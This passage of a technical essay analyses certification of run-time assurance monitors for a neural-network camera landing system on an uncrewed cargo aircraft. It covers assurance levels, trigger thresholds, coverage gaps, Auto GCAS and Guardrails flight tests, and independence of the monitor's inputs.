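This is only partly a dispute between NASA and the standards body. Brat and Pai published their recommendations as preliminary. Peterson and colleagues, whose study NASA and the FAA funded jointly, allow the complex function a lower DAL or possibly none. Pai also co-wrote the paper by Fenn and colleagues, so the two strictest positions are not independent.

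Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how good the monitor is. If it caught every dangerous failure and recovery always worked, the quality of the network would affect only how often the aircraft had to go around. A real monitor misses some failures, so the accident rate also depends on how often the network fails. Evidence about the network therefore supports the safety case directly, which is what Brat and Pai mean by defence in depth.

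ASTM warns against using RTA to excuse a poor complex function, so the function still needs to meet some standard of quality. For the camera network, that standard might consist of error limits on a set of test runways, a record of the weather and lighting in the training images, and a maximum rate of go-arounds. An applicant could meet this standard and still fall short of DAL C, so heeding ASTM's warning is not enough to satisfy ARP4754A.

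F3269's position is reasonable for a geofence, whose monitor does not rely on the complex function for the aircraft's location. Brat and Pai's argument is stronger for perception, at least while the monitor depends on the network for any of its data, because the failures the monitor misses are then likely to be the network's own. But they do not specify what evidence would be enough for a network, so an applicant who accepts their principle still has to agree the details with the authority.

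### Partial credit

Evidence that a function works under limited conditions is a middle option between no evidence and a full DAL. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) looks for a way to make autopilots affordable for small aircraft. A simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install on a Cessna C-182 and could be worth more than the airframe. The paper proposes pairing a cheap uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that returns control to the pilot when necessary.

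Hook and colleagues also suggested that the autopilot "need not be a total black box". They argued that the case for certification is better with at least some evidence that the controller works in part of the flight envelope under stated conditions. They also said developers should design the controller with RTA in mind, or instrument its code so that the reasons for its outputs are visible during flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as partial credit for development assurance already completed.

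For the camera network, the stated conditions might be daylight, a dry runway and a runway from the tested set. Test results under those conditions would support using the network under them, and the applicant would prohibit approaches under any others. It is hard to confirm that the conditions hold. An operator can check the time and the runway before departure, but fresh snow or a resurfaced strip might appear only in the images. No rule converts a number of successful test approaches into a DAL, so the applicant and the authority also have to agree on how much partial credit the results justify.

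Hook and colleagues give reliable inertial and guidance inputs as an example of a stated condition. In an early trial on a small uncrewed aircraft, they deliberately broke that condition by feeding the autopilot unreliable position data. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and handed control to a human pilot when the change was too large. It triggered several times in every test flight, and they reported limited but successful results. The monitor would miss a steady error, as would the input manager's consistency check.

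### Relying on the network for assured data

Peterson and colleagues come close to arguing for the assured-data claim. In their scheme, the output of an untrusted function becomes trusted once a trusted monitor has checked it. By this reasoning, a monitored network could supply an offset that other systems may use. But their scheme assumes that everything entering the RTA system is already trusted. If the monitor checks *ŷ* only against itself, the applicant has assumed that *ŷ* can be trusted, which is what the claim has to show.

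Fenn and colleagues identify a related problem when a monitor uses inputs that the complex function has already processed through routine steps such as range checks. Either the monitor and the complex function end up at the same assurance level, which defeats the purpose of RTA, or developers have to raise the complex function to the monitor's level. The problem is worse when a neural network does the processing, because developers could at least rewrite a range check to DAL A.

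The solution is to check the data against another source, and aviation has a precedent. Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, which is precise but vulnerable to faults and spoofing. Torens and colleagues describe industry rules that let collision-avoidance equipment manoeuvre an uncrewed aircraft automatically only in response to broadcasts that a second sensor has confirmed. Among other limits, the two sources must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in range and 200 feet in altitude, and the equipment must repeat the check every ten seconds.

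An aircraft can use a broadcast from another aircraft, even though nobody has assured the transmitter, if it compares the broadcast with data from a second sensor. The certification credit is for the comparison and the second sensor. An applicant could seek credit for the network's offset in the same way, and the network would not need the monitor's design assurance level (DAL).

### An allocation for the cargo aircraft

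The allocation below rests on these assumptions:

- Passenger aircraft use a taxiway beside the runway. If the network's offset is wrong and nothing detects it, the cargo aircraft could leave the runway and hit one of them. The failure condition is catastrophic, so the landing function needs DAL A.
- No remote pilot can intervene in time.
- If the camera system fails and the monitor detects it, the aircraft goes around and diverts to an airport where it can land by other means. This condition is major, which calls for DAL C.
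- The authority accepts ARP4754A as Fenn and colleagues interpret it, and the applicant takes credit for the architecture nowhere else.

| Component | Monitor's only offset is *ŷ* | Monitor has an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager, safety monitor and RTA switch | A | A |
| Recovery function, with its inertial and air data | A | A |
| Independent source of the offset | Not fitted | A |
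| Steering controller | C | C |
| Network | A | C |

The steering controller can be at DAL C in both designs. If it steers the aircraft away from the centreline, an accurate offset reveals the problem and the monitor orders a go-around. In the design without an independent source, that accurate offset has to come from the network. The network is then part of the monitoring as well as the steering, so it needs DAL A. Its developers cannot produce the evidence DAL A requires, so the design cannot be certified.

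The network can drop to DAL C if an independent source reveals every dangerous network error in all approved conditions. The source needs DAL A because the monitor relies on it. The applicant must then provide DAL C evidence for the network or persuade the authority to accept something else, such as test results under stated conditions. An applicant who relied on F3269 alone would assign no level to the network and make the bounding claim instead.

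The result depends on the assumptions about the airport. At a remote cargo strip with only a few people nearby, an undetected wrong offset might be hazardous instead of catastrophic. The RTA components would then need DAL B, and another two-level reduction would put the network at D, where DO-178C does not require low-level requirements. The network could be at D only if losing the camera system were no worse than minor, because a major condition requires DAL C by itself. The FAA's table for small airplanes is stricter and allows a secondary system at DAL D for a hazardous condition only in Class I.

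## Setting the bounds, the coverage and the timing

Suppose the cargo aircraft carries an independent source that measures its offset from the centreline, and the input manager has assured the result, so the safety monitor has a reliable position. The monitor's designers still have to decide how far the aircraft may stray, how early the monitor must act, and in which conditions the aircraft may use the camera to fly the approach.

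### From the hazard to the predefined bound

Designers derive a predefined bound from the harm it should prevent. For the cargo aircraft, the harm begins when a wheel leaves the pavement at touchdown, because the aircraft could then veer into traffic on the taxiway. Suppose the runway is 24 m wide and the outer edges of the main wheels are 1.5 m from the middle of the aircraft. A wheel then leaves the pavement once the offset exceeds 10.5 m. The designers set the bound at 10 m, which leaves half a metre for effects they have not modelled, such as a slightly crooked touchdown.

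ASTM lets a bound be static or dynamic, as long as the designers determine it during design. A dynamic bound could be wider when the aircraft is far from the runway and has time to correct a 15 m deviation, then narrow to 10 m near touchdown. A fixed 10 m is simpler to verify, so the example keeps it.

An aircraft can be inside its bound and still be unable to avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. They therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, all states that currently break no limit, from the smaller *safe set*, the states from which a controller can avoid ever breaking one.

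The same reasoning applies sideways. If the aircraft drifts outward at speed *v* and the recovery function can slow that drift at a rate *a*, the aircraft needs *v*²/2*a* of room to stop. It is in the safe set only if

|*y*| + *v*²/2*a* ≤ 10

If *a* is 0.8 m/s², an aircraft 9 m off the centreline can still recover if it is not drifting. If it is drifting outward at 2 m/s, it needs another 2.5 m to stop drifting, so it will cross the bound whatever the monitor does.

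### From the bound to the trigger threshold

The trigger threshold has to allow for both the stopping distance and the time the RTA system takes to react. The 2017 edition of F3269 divided that time into stages, and the 2021 edition includes a timing example in an appendix. The table applies the 2017 stages to the cargo aircraft, which drifts outward at 2 m/s.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Drift |
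|---|---|---|---|
| Input delay | The source measures the offset and the input manager checks it | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Decision delay | The monitor compares the offset with its threshold and the RTA switch acts | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| Recovery delay | The recovery function begins to move the aircraft | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| Vehicle response | The drift falls steadily from 2 m/s to zero | 2.5 s | 2.5 m |

Nothing slows the aircraft during the first 0.5 s, so it covers 1 m. Over the next 2.5 s its average drift is 1 m/s, which adds 2.5 m. The measured offset can also be wrong by up to 1.5 m. If *B* is the bound, *d* the total delay, *r* the response time and *ε* the largest error, then

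threshold = *B* − *v*(*d* + *r*/2) − *ε* = 10 − 3.5 − 1.5 = 5 m

In the worst case, the monitor reads 5 m when the aircraft is at 6.5 m. The aircraft reaches 7.5 m before the recovery takes effect, and it stops drifting at exactly 10 m. That leaves no allowance for a gust during the recovery, which is why ASTM's 2017 edition suggested that designers might add a safety buffer. The delays must also be worst-case values. If the input manager usually takes 0.2 s but occasionally takes 0.5 s, the aircraft can travel another 0.6 m.

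A slower monitor or a less accurate source reduces the threshold quickly:

| Case | Distance travelled | Largest error | Trigger threshold | Smallest true offset that can trigger a go-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.5 m | 1.5 m | 5 m | 3.5 m |
| Delays of 1.5 s | 5.5 m | 1.5 m | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| Error of up to 3 m | 3.5 m | 3 m | 3.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Both | 5.5 m | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |

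The last column shows how much room the complex function has to work in. Measurement error reduces this room in two ways: the designers must lower the threshold in case the source reads too low, and the source may also read too high when the aircraft is well placed. Together, these effects could cause the monitor to trigger a go-around while the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. The calculation also needs an upper bound on the error that holds for every approach, not an average.

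Drift speed has an even stronger effect, because stopping distance grows with its square. At 3 m/s and the same deceleration, the aircraft travels about 7.1 m and the threshold falls to 1.4 m. At 1 m/s, the threshold could be as high as 7.4 m. ASTM allows dynamic thresholds, so this one could depend on the measured drift. The monitor would then interfere less on calm days, but it would need assured drift data with an error limit. A fixed threshold of 5 m doesn't need this data, but it is valid only if the drift never exceeds 2 m/s, an assumption the designers have to justify.

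### Finding the gaps in coverage

Nagarajan and colleagues describe how to work out RTA coverage. Designers first define the conditions in which they want the complex function to operate, in terms of whatever dimensions matter, such as speed or sensor range. For coverage at each operating point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe. If either is missing, they must develop one or prohibit operation at that point, however well the complex function performs there.

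Crosswind is one dimension for the cargo aircraft. Suppose crosswinds above 15 knots could push it sideways faster than 2 m/s. The monitor would still detect the drift, but too late for the go-around to keep the aircraft within 10 m. The designers could adopt the dynamic threshold or prohibit camera approaches in stronger crosswinds. A prohibition is easy to apply here, because the operator can check the wind before the approach.

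The ground roll is harder because an aircraft that has landed and slowed down may not have enough speed or runway left to climb away, so the designers can no longer rely on a go-around. They cannot prohibit the ground roll, since every landing includes one. They need a second recovery function, perhaps one that brakes to a stop while holding the runway heading, and a second threshold calculated from that function's response.

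ASTM defines monitor coverage as the union of what the individual monitors cover, and does the same for recovery functions. Under a literal reading, a speed monitor and a braking function would together cover the ground roll, although neither can detect or correct a sideways drift. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the recovery function must suit the misbehaviour. An assessor should therefore check each dangerous failure against a specific monitor and recovery function.

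Coverage also ends if the independent source fails on final approach, because the monitor can no longer detect whether the aircraft has reached 5 m. The monitor should command the go-around immediately, while it is still possible.

Some run-time assurance systems are designed with gaps in their coverage. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) forbid it to activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. In most of those conditions a pilot is flying the aircraft and can avoid the ground without help, but the cargo aircraft has nobody to do this during gaps in its coverage.

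### Nuisance triggers, chattering and repeated recoveries

A *nuisance trigger* is a recovery that was not needed. The developers of Auto GCAS needed a measurable definition, so in 1995 they had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues explain the resulting criterion using *time available*, which is how long a recovery can be delayed before its path would touch the ground. A recovery that begins with less than 1.5 s available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

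The developers cared about this because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Nobody aboard the cargo aircraft can switch off its monitor, but unnecessary go-arounds use fuel and expose the aircraft to another approach. They also give the operator a reason to ask for a higher threshold, which the timing calculation may not allow.

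Suppose the aircraft wanders up to 3 m from the centreline on an ordinary approach. If the monitor's error is at most 1.5 m, it reads no more than 4.5 m, which is below its 5 m threshold. If the error can reach 3 m, the threshold is 3.5 m and the monitor could read 6 m, so some ordinary approaches would end in a go-around. Faster steering corrections could reduce the wander, but a more accurate source for the monitor would help more.

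Designers can also make the monitor wait for several readings in a row, which filters out brief errors. Waiting for three readings 0.1 s apart adds 0.2 s to the decision delay. The aircraft can drift another 0.4 m in that time, so the threshold must drop to 4.6 m, barely above the largest ordinary reading. A longer wait would create more nuisance triggers than it prevented.

*Chattering* is rapid switching between functions. If the monitor returned control as soon as the offset fell below 5 m, a faulty complex function could steer the aircraft out again, and the cycle would repeat every few seconds close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design *unlatched*. A *latched* design keeps the recovery function in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The cargo aircraft should latch its go-around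 until it reaches a safe height, because an interrupted climb could be more dangerous than the original drift.

Latching does not prevent the same problem from returning on the next approach. When go-arounds recur, the trusted offset helps engineers find the reason. If the aircraft actually reached 5 m each time, the complex function, or a wind it cannot handle, is probably responsible. If the aircraft was near the centreline, the fault lies in the monitor or its source. The designers could limit the aircraft to two attempts before it diverts, which preserves fuel and avoids relying on the monitor indefinitely to catch the errors of a poor complex function.

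### What the recovery function has to perceive

A recovery function may use only assured data, so the less data it needs, the easier it is to build. The go-around needs the aircraft's attitude, speed and height. To stop the sideways drift, it also needs the runway's direction, which is stored before the flight. It does not need the runway's location. The climb path must be free of obstacles, which the designers can check in advance for each approved runway.

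However, a go-around only postpones the landing. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and vertical-takeoff aircraft can stop somewhere safe, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft may have to end a recovery in a loiter circle. Loitering is safe only while the fuel lasts. The cargo aircraft's designers should therefore count the diversion and the landing after it as part of the recovery.

An emergency landing away from an airport requires much more perception, because the aircraft would have to find a site free of people, buildings and wires. If a neural network chose the site from camera images, the recovery function would depend on unassured data and would have the same certification problem as the function it replaced.

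Landing at an airport avoids most of this search, because choosing an airport from a stored list is far easier than recognising a clear field from the air. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the FAA and EASA have approved an emergency system for a Pilatus aircraft. If the pilot is incapacitated, the system selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft. The aircraft still has to locate itself relative to the runway, so a cargo aircraft that used this kind of landing for recovery would need an assured position accurate enough for touchdown.

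### Auto GCAS in service

Auto GCAS is the best evidence that run-time assurance works with trusted inputs. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and digital terrain data stored on board. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with the terrain database. Because surveyors have already mapped the ground, the aircraft only has to know where it is, without perceiving the terrain itself.

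Auto GCAS always recovers the aircraft by rolling the wings level, then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. It predicts where this manoeuvre would take the aircraft and starts it when the predicted path meets the terrain profile plus a buffer. The trigger therefore varies with the aircraft's speed and dive angle, whereas the cargo aircraft's is fixed at 5 m. Pilots can select a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives fewer nuisance triggers but less protection.

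The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the top priority, "do no harm", with a failed inertial navigation system, which could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks guard against such failures. Even a system with normally reliable inputs has to check them before it takes control.

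Shapiro reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative of service, they rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. This is strong evidence for a system that backs up a trained pilot, but it is far from enough to prove that recovery almost never fails.

The system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the same figures given in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, for a total of 15 aircraft. In one of the F-22 cases, a pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020 and lost control. These totals include only successes, so nobody can calculate a miss probability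 from them.

The US military is still extending the approach to more aircraft. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy said Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades (quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes a similar system for older Hornets that took control seconds before a simulated collision and pulled the jet to a safe altitude.

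Auto GCAS monitors a pilot, but its record supports the monitor, the timing and the recovery, all of which would work much the same way if software were flying.

### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

A more recent system blends the two functions' commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. The tests covered 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits.

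The Guardrails system uses a *control barrier function*, whose value stays at or above zero while the aircraft is safe. For an altitude floor, the calculation starts with the height above the floor. Guardrails then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The safety value *h* is the smallest margin along that path, including a check that the aircraft completes the turn. Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails checks whether a recovery started now would still work.

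The command sent to the aircraft is

*u* = (1 − *λ*) *u*(pilot) + *λ* *u*(backup), where *λ* = e^(−*β* max(0, *h*))

Far from any limit, *h* is large, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, *λ* is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. The constant *β* determines how late and how sharply control passes from the pilot to the backup.

Guardrails kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. Guardrails also kept it inside a geofence for about 25 seconds while the pilot repeatedly tried to roll towards the boundary. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, including combinations of altitude, geofence and load limits.

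The load limit held less exactly. Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load sometimes exceeded that by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the simplified model. If 4 g had been a predefined bound under F3269, each overshoot would have been a failure of the RTA system. Singletary and colleagues suggest a tighter limit on the commanded load, which would serve the same purpose as a trigger threshold set inside the bound.

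Blending also did not remove the trade-offs of switching. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, *λ* fluctuated and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Guardrails also began to intervene rather far from the floor. A sharper blending function could reduce both effects, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control near the limits. Blending would also be difficult for an applicant under F3269, because the standard requires the output to come from exactly one source at a time and a blended command comes from two.

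VISTA's own systems supplied the aircraft's state, including its position, altitude, attitude and load. The team set numerical limits before each test, so Guardrails never had to recognise anything outside the aircraft. The model left out wind, which is a main cause of sideways drift on a landing approach.

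## Tracing what the monitor's inputs depend on

The cargo aircraft's 5 m trigger threshold works only if the monitor compares it with an offset within 1.5 m of the true one. The timing calculation took that offset from an independent source. In a real design, an input that looks independent may come from the network or its camera several steps back. An assessor therefore has to trace each of the monitor's inputs to its origin and identify which network failures would also corrupt that input.

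### Why a monitor cannot check an estimate against itself

Take a monitor whose only offset is the network's estimate *ŷ*, and compare two approaches:

| | Good approach | Bad approach |
|---|---|---|
| True offset *y* | 0 m | −12 m |
| Network's error *e* | 0 m | +12 m |
| Estimate *ŷ* = *y* + *e* | 0 m | 0 m |

The monitor's decision depends only on its input, which is zero on both approaches, so its decision is the same on both. If it orders a go-around on the bad approach, it also orders one on the good approach.

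This holds whether the monitor compares a value with a threshold or runs a second neural network, and developing it to DAL A would not change the result. Adding randomness does not help either. If the monitor triggers with probability *p* when it reads zero, it misses the bad approach with probability 1 − *p* and produces a nuisance trigger on the good approach with probability *p*. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of these failures would therefore also abort 99 per cent of perfect approaches.

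Since *y* = *ŷ* − *e*, any reading, zero or not, is compatible with any true offset unless *e* is bounded. If the designers could prove that the error never exceeds 1.5 m, the bad approach could not happen, and the monitor could use *ŷ* as well as it could use an independent source. But proving that bound would amount to proving the assured-data claim, which the designers cannot do from the monitor's own readings.

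The error could also develop during the approach, with the network gradually shifting from the centreline to the taxiway edge and its error growing by 0.2 m every second. The controller would then keep *ŷ* close to zero by steering left at the same rate.

| Time | Network's error | True offset | Monitor that reads *ŷ* | Monitor with an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | −1.5 to +1.5 m |
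| 15 s | +3 m | −3 m | 0 m | −4.5 to −1.5 m |
| 25 s | +5 m | −5 m | 0 m | −6.5 to −3.5 m, may trigger |
| 32.5 s | +6.5 m | −6.5 m | 0 m | −8 to −5 m, certain to trigger |
| 50 s | +10 m | −10 m | 0 m | Go-around already under way |
| 60 s | +12 m | −12 m | 0 m | Go-around already under way |

The monitor with the independent source triggers by the time the aircraft is 6.5 m off the centreline. At this slow drift, the aircraft then moves about 0.1 m further. Even at the 2 m/s the designers allowed for, it would stop at 10 m. The monitor that reads *ŷ* records perfect tracking throughout, including when the aircraft crosses its predefined bound at 50 s.

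### What a history and an aircraft model can add

The input manager's consistency check compares successive estimates with the aircraft's measured motion. A monitor can extend that comparison over the whole approach by subtracting the sideways distance moved since the start, *y*(*t*) − *y*(0), from the network's estimate:

*ŷ*(*t*) − [*y*(*t*) − *y*(0)] = *y*(0) + *e*(*t*)

The starting offset *y*(0) is constant, so any change in this quantity is a change in the network's error. The comparison reveals sudden jumps, an output that freezes while the aircraft moves, and a network that reports only half of each movement. It cannot distinguish the true starting offset from an error present from the start.

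A better aircraft model would not remove this limit. An aircraft flying parallel to the centreline but 12 m to its left needs the same heading, bank and speed as one on the centreline, and its accelerometers and gyroscopes give the same readings. To distinguish the two positions, the monitor needs an input that locates the aircraft relative to the runway.

The accuracy of the inertial sensors determines whether the monitor catches a slowly growing error. If their sideways velocity can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the monitor has to tolerate a disagreement that grows at that rate, or it would abort good approaches. In the example, the aircraft moves left at 0.2 m/s while *ŷ* stays at zero. If the inertial system reports 0.1 m/s to the left, the disagreement grows at only 0.1 m/s, which is within tolerance, and the aircraft leaves its bounds undetected.

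If the velocity error is at most 0.02 m/s, a position error that passes the monitor can grow at no more than 0.04 m/s. At that rate, it would take 250 s to carry the aircraft 10 m off course, which is longer than many final approaches. Good inertial sensors can therefore protect a short approach if the monitor starts from a correct position, so the assessor has to find out where that position came from.

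### Following each input to its source

Brat and Pai recommend that developers identify and manage the dependencies between the monitor and the system it observes (SWS-RV-1.SA1.2.1), but they do not prescribe a method. One starting point is *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a hazard analysis based on a diagram of every control action and feedback path. For each path, analysts ask what would happen if the signal were missing, inappropriate, mistimed or of the wrong duration.

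Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a proposed flight test. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader, while an RTA system prevented collisions and enforced a geofence. The analysis produces a list of common-cause scenarios as well as safety requirements. An assessor could use the same kind of diagram to trace a monitor's inputs, working backwards from its decision:

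1. List everything that can affect the decision. This includes live measurements, stored runway coordinates, thresholds, starting values, and any signal that can disable the monitor or choose between its sources.
2. For each item, find every function that can set or change it, then repeat the search for that function's own inputs. Stop only at a physical sensor, a surveyed or calculated constant, or a person.
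3. Mark every path that passes through the network, its camera, its image processing or its training data. Also mark sensors that the same weather, lighting or power failure could affect.
4. At each mark, assume that the network is dangerously wrong for that reason and work out what the monitor would read.
5. Remove the dependency, show that the monitor would still trigger, or prohibit operation in the conditions that cause the problem.

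Starting values and resets are easy to miss because they act only occasionally. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration that shows why they matter. The demonstration used the 2017 edition of F3269 and a task similar to the camera landing. A network estimated an aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images and steered it along runways and taxiways. The RTA system could slow or halt the aircraft.

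Three monitors estimated the sideways error by other means. One integrated velocity from GPS, one detected the painted line with conventional computer vision, and one integrated acceleration from inertial sensors. A selector used the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence. To provoke failures, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

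The GPS and inertial monitors can both depend on the computer-vision estimate, even though the three monitors use different sensors. A monitor that integrates velocity needs a starting position. In this design, the computer-vision estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from GPS or computer vision. If the computer-vision monitor followed a taxiway edge, one reset could pass that error to the GPS monitor and then to the inertial monitor. All three would then agree on the wrong line, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

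An assessor would want to know what checks the computer-vision estimate must pass before it can reset anything. The monitors use different methods, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a paper on the same demonstration, calls them diverse, but monitors with different methods can still start from the same wrong position. On the cargo aircraft, taking the starting position from a source that does not use the camera would keep errors in the computer-vision estimate from reaching the monitors this way.

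Where a path ends at a camera, the applicant should write down what must be true of that camera. Safety arguments often omit this. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examines the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. It finds that assumptions about perception support safety guarantees less often than they support guarantees of feasibility or performance, even though perception errors can cause unsafe behaviour. Making an assumption explicit, such as a maximum misalignment of the camera, at least lets engineers test it.

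### Five kinds of dependency

Three of Brat and Pai's recommendations apply to the results of the trace. Under SWS-RV-5, conditions that make the monitored system fail must not impair the monitor or make it unavailable. SWS-RV-1.SA4 calls for independence "to the extent possible". SWS-RV-3.SA1.2.1 requires the monitor to confirm that its inputs are valid and trusted. Only the recommendation on independence is qualified, so an applicant could separate the monitor from the network as far as possible and still not satisfy SWS-RV-5.

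These are preliminary recommendations, so not following one does not by itself rule out approval. The relevant F3269 requirements are those for dynamic consistency checking (IM-003) and the monitor's inputs (IM-004). Neither document lists the five dependencies below, so the table is based on an interpretation of their general wording. The table omits the prefix "SWS-" from the NASA numbers.

| What the monitor depends on | F3269-21 | NASA recommendations |
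|---|---|---|
| The network's estimate | An inertial check may satisfy the wording of IM-003, but steady errors pass, so the data is not assured as IM-004 needs | Breaks RV-5, RV-1.SA4 and RV-3.SA1.2.1 |
| The network's confidence or internal values | Not assured, because no independent measurement can confirm them | Breaks the same three |
| The same camera, with different software | Two estimates from one image are not independent measurements for IM-003 | RV-5 can hold for faults inside the network but not for camera faults |
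| Other sensors that the same weather defeats | Can comply in good conditions; no RTA coverage in weather that defeats the monitor | Breaks RV-5 unless the applicant prohibits that weather |
| Limits derived from the network's training data | Breaks the requirement to develop RTA components to their specified assurance level if the limits lack evidence at that level | Breaks RV-1 if the limits do not come from validated system requirements |

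A monitor may still receive the network's estimate, *ŷ*, to check it. F3269 allows monitoring of the complex function's output, and comparing *ŷ* with an independent offset requires both values. The dependency becomes dangerous when the monitor uses *ŷ* as its evidence of where the aircraft is.

The network's confidence comes from the same image and learned weights as its estimate, so it may add less information than it appears to. A taxiway edge can be as sharp and straight as a centreline, so a network that mistakes the edge for the centreline may be fully confident. If a good and a bad approach give the same estimate and confidence, the monitor again has to treat them alike. Fenn and colleagues similarly consider uncertainty estimates hard to trust when a network can be wrong with high confidence.

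Low confidence can still be a useful reason for an extra go-around. The monitor should not let high confidence cancel a trigger from another source, because the network could then block a correct intervention. The Collins system had a fourth monitor, which checked whether the current image resembled the training data. Cofer describes using it to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command. That use needs stronger evidence than one that can only stop the aircraft.

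A monitor that shares the camera but not the network can catch mistakes specific to the network. For example, conventional line-detection software might find the true centreline while the network follows the taxiway. But if the camera mount shifts one degree out of alignment, a point 700 m ahead appears about 12 m to one side. Two programs that calculate the offset from the direction of that point would make the same error, however different their code. A dirty lens or low sun could also affect both.

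Using another sensor removes the monitor's dependence on the camera, but the same weather may still affect both sensors. Fog can blind both a camera and a laser scanner. Snow can hide painted markings from both a camera and a scanner that finds paint by its reflectivity. If the second sensor reports that it has no valid measurement, the monitor can order a go-around immediately. A plausible but wrong position, such as one based on the edge of a ploughed strip, is worse because the monitor may accept it. The applicant can prohibit approaches in such weather, but then needs a way to detect it without the camera.

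Limits derived from training data are harder to find because no wire or software interface connects them to the network. For example, engineers might have calculated the 1.5 m error allowance for the independent source from the same approaches they used to train the network. If all of those took place in summer, both the network and the allowance might be wrong in winter. Fenn and colleagues point out that the conditions for switching to a backup may be a safety property, yet developers may define them while building the network, with less rigour than the monitor requires.

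Two NASA recommendations deal with this problem. SWS-RV-1 requires the monitor's specification to come from system-level requirements and from assumptions that domain experts have validated. SWS-RTM-DP1 requires developers to verify that the monitor will operate in the conditions they assumed for it. Engineers could comply by measuring the source's error in a separate campaign that covers every season and approved runway.

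### Where the complex function ends

The applicant's choice of boundary for the complex function determines which monitor inputs count as depending on it. For example, an applicant could put only the steering controller inside the boundary and describe the network as a sensor. On paper, the monitor would no longer take data from the complex function, but it would read the same *ŷ* and miss the same error. F3269 still prevents this, because the monitor needs assured data and the network's output is unassured wherever the applicant draws the boundary.

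The boundary also affects the software around the network. On the cargo aircraft, *pre-processing* might crop each image to the area where the runway should be and adjust its brightness. *Post-processing* might smooth the offset over several images. If the monitor uses the results of these steps, the assurance levels conflict in the same way as with shared range checks.

Fenn and colleagues also consider a narrower boundary that contains only the learned model. One or both processing steps then need the monitor's assurance level. For the cargo aircraft, this would mean DAL A software for cropping and smoothing, which is feasible because engineers can write requirements for both. However, this would assure only that the software crops and smooths correctly, and the offset would still come from the network.

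Giving the monitor raw data and its own assured input checks avoids reliance on the shared software, but Fenn and colleagues warn that differences in timing and synchronisation could defeat the monitor. If the monitor compares a new measurement with an offset from an image half a second older, an aircraft drifting at 2 m/s will have moved 1 m. The designers have to either allow an extra metre of disagreement or timestamp each measurement and correct for the delay.

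Processing can also remove evidence that the monitor needs. A 12 m jump in a tenth of a second is an obvious fault, but smoothing over three seconds turns it into a gradual change of 4 m/s. The input manager should therefore check the estimate both before and after smoothing.

### When the check is itself perception

Even a carefully drawn boundary does not help if the monitor has to interpret the scene. Fenn and colleagues identify this problem in a design for road vehicles that replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value. For example, a car that is unsure how slippery the road is can assume it is very slippery. An adaptive version of the design accepts more uncertainty when the situation is less risky.

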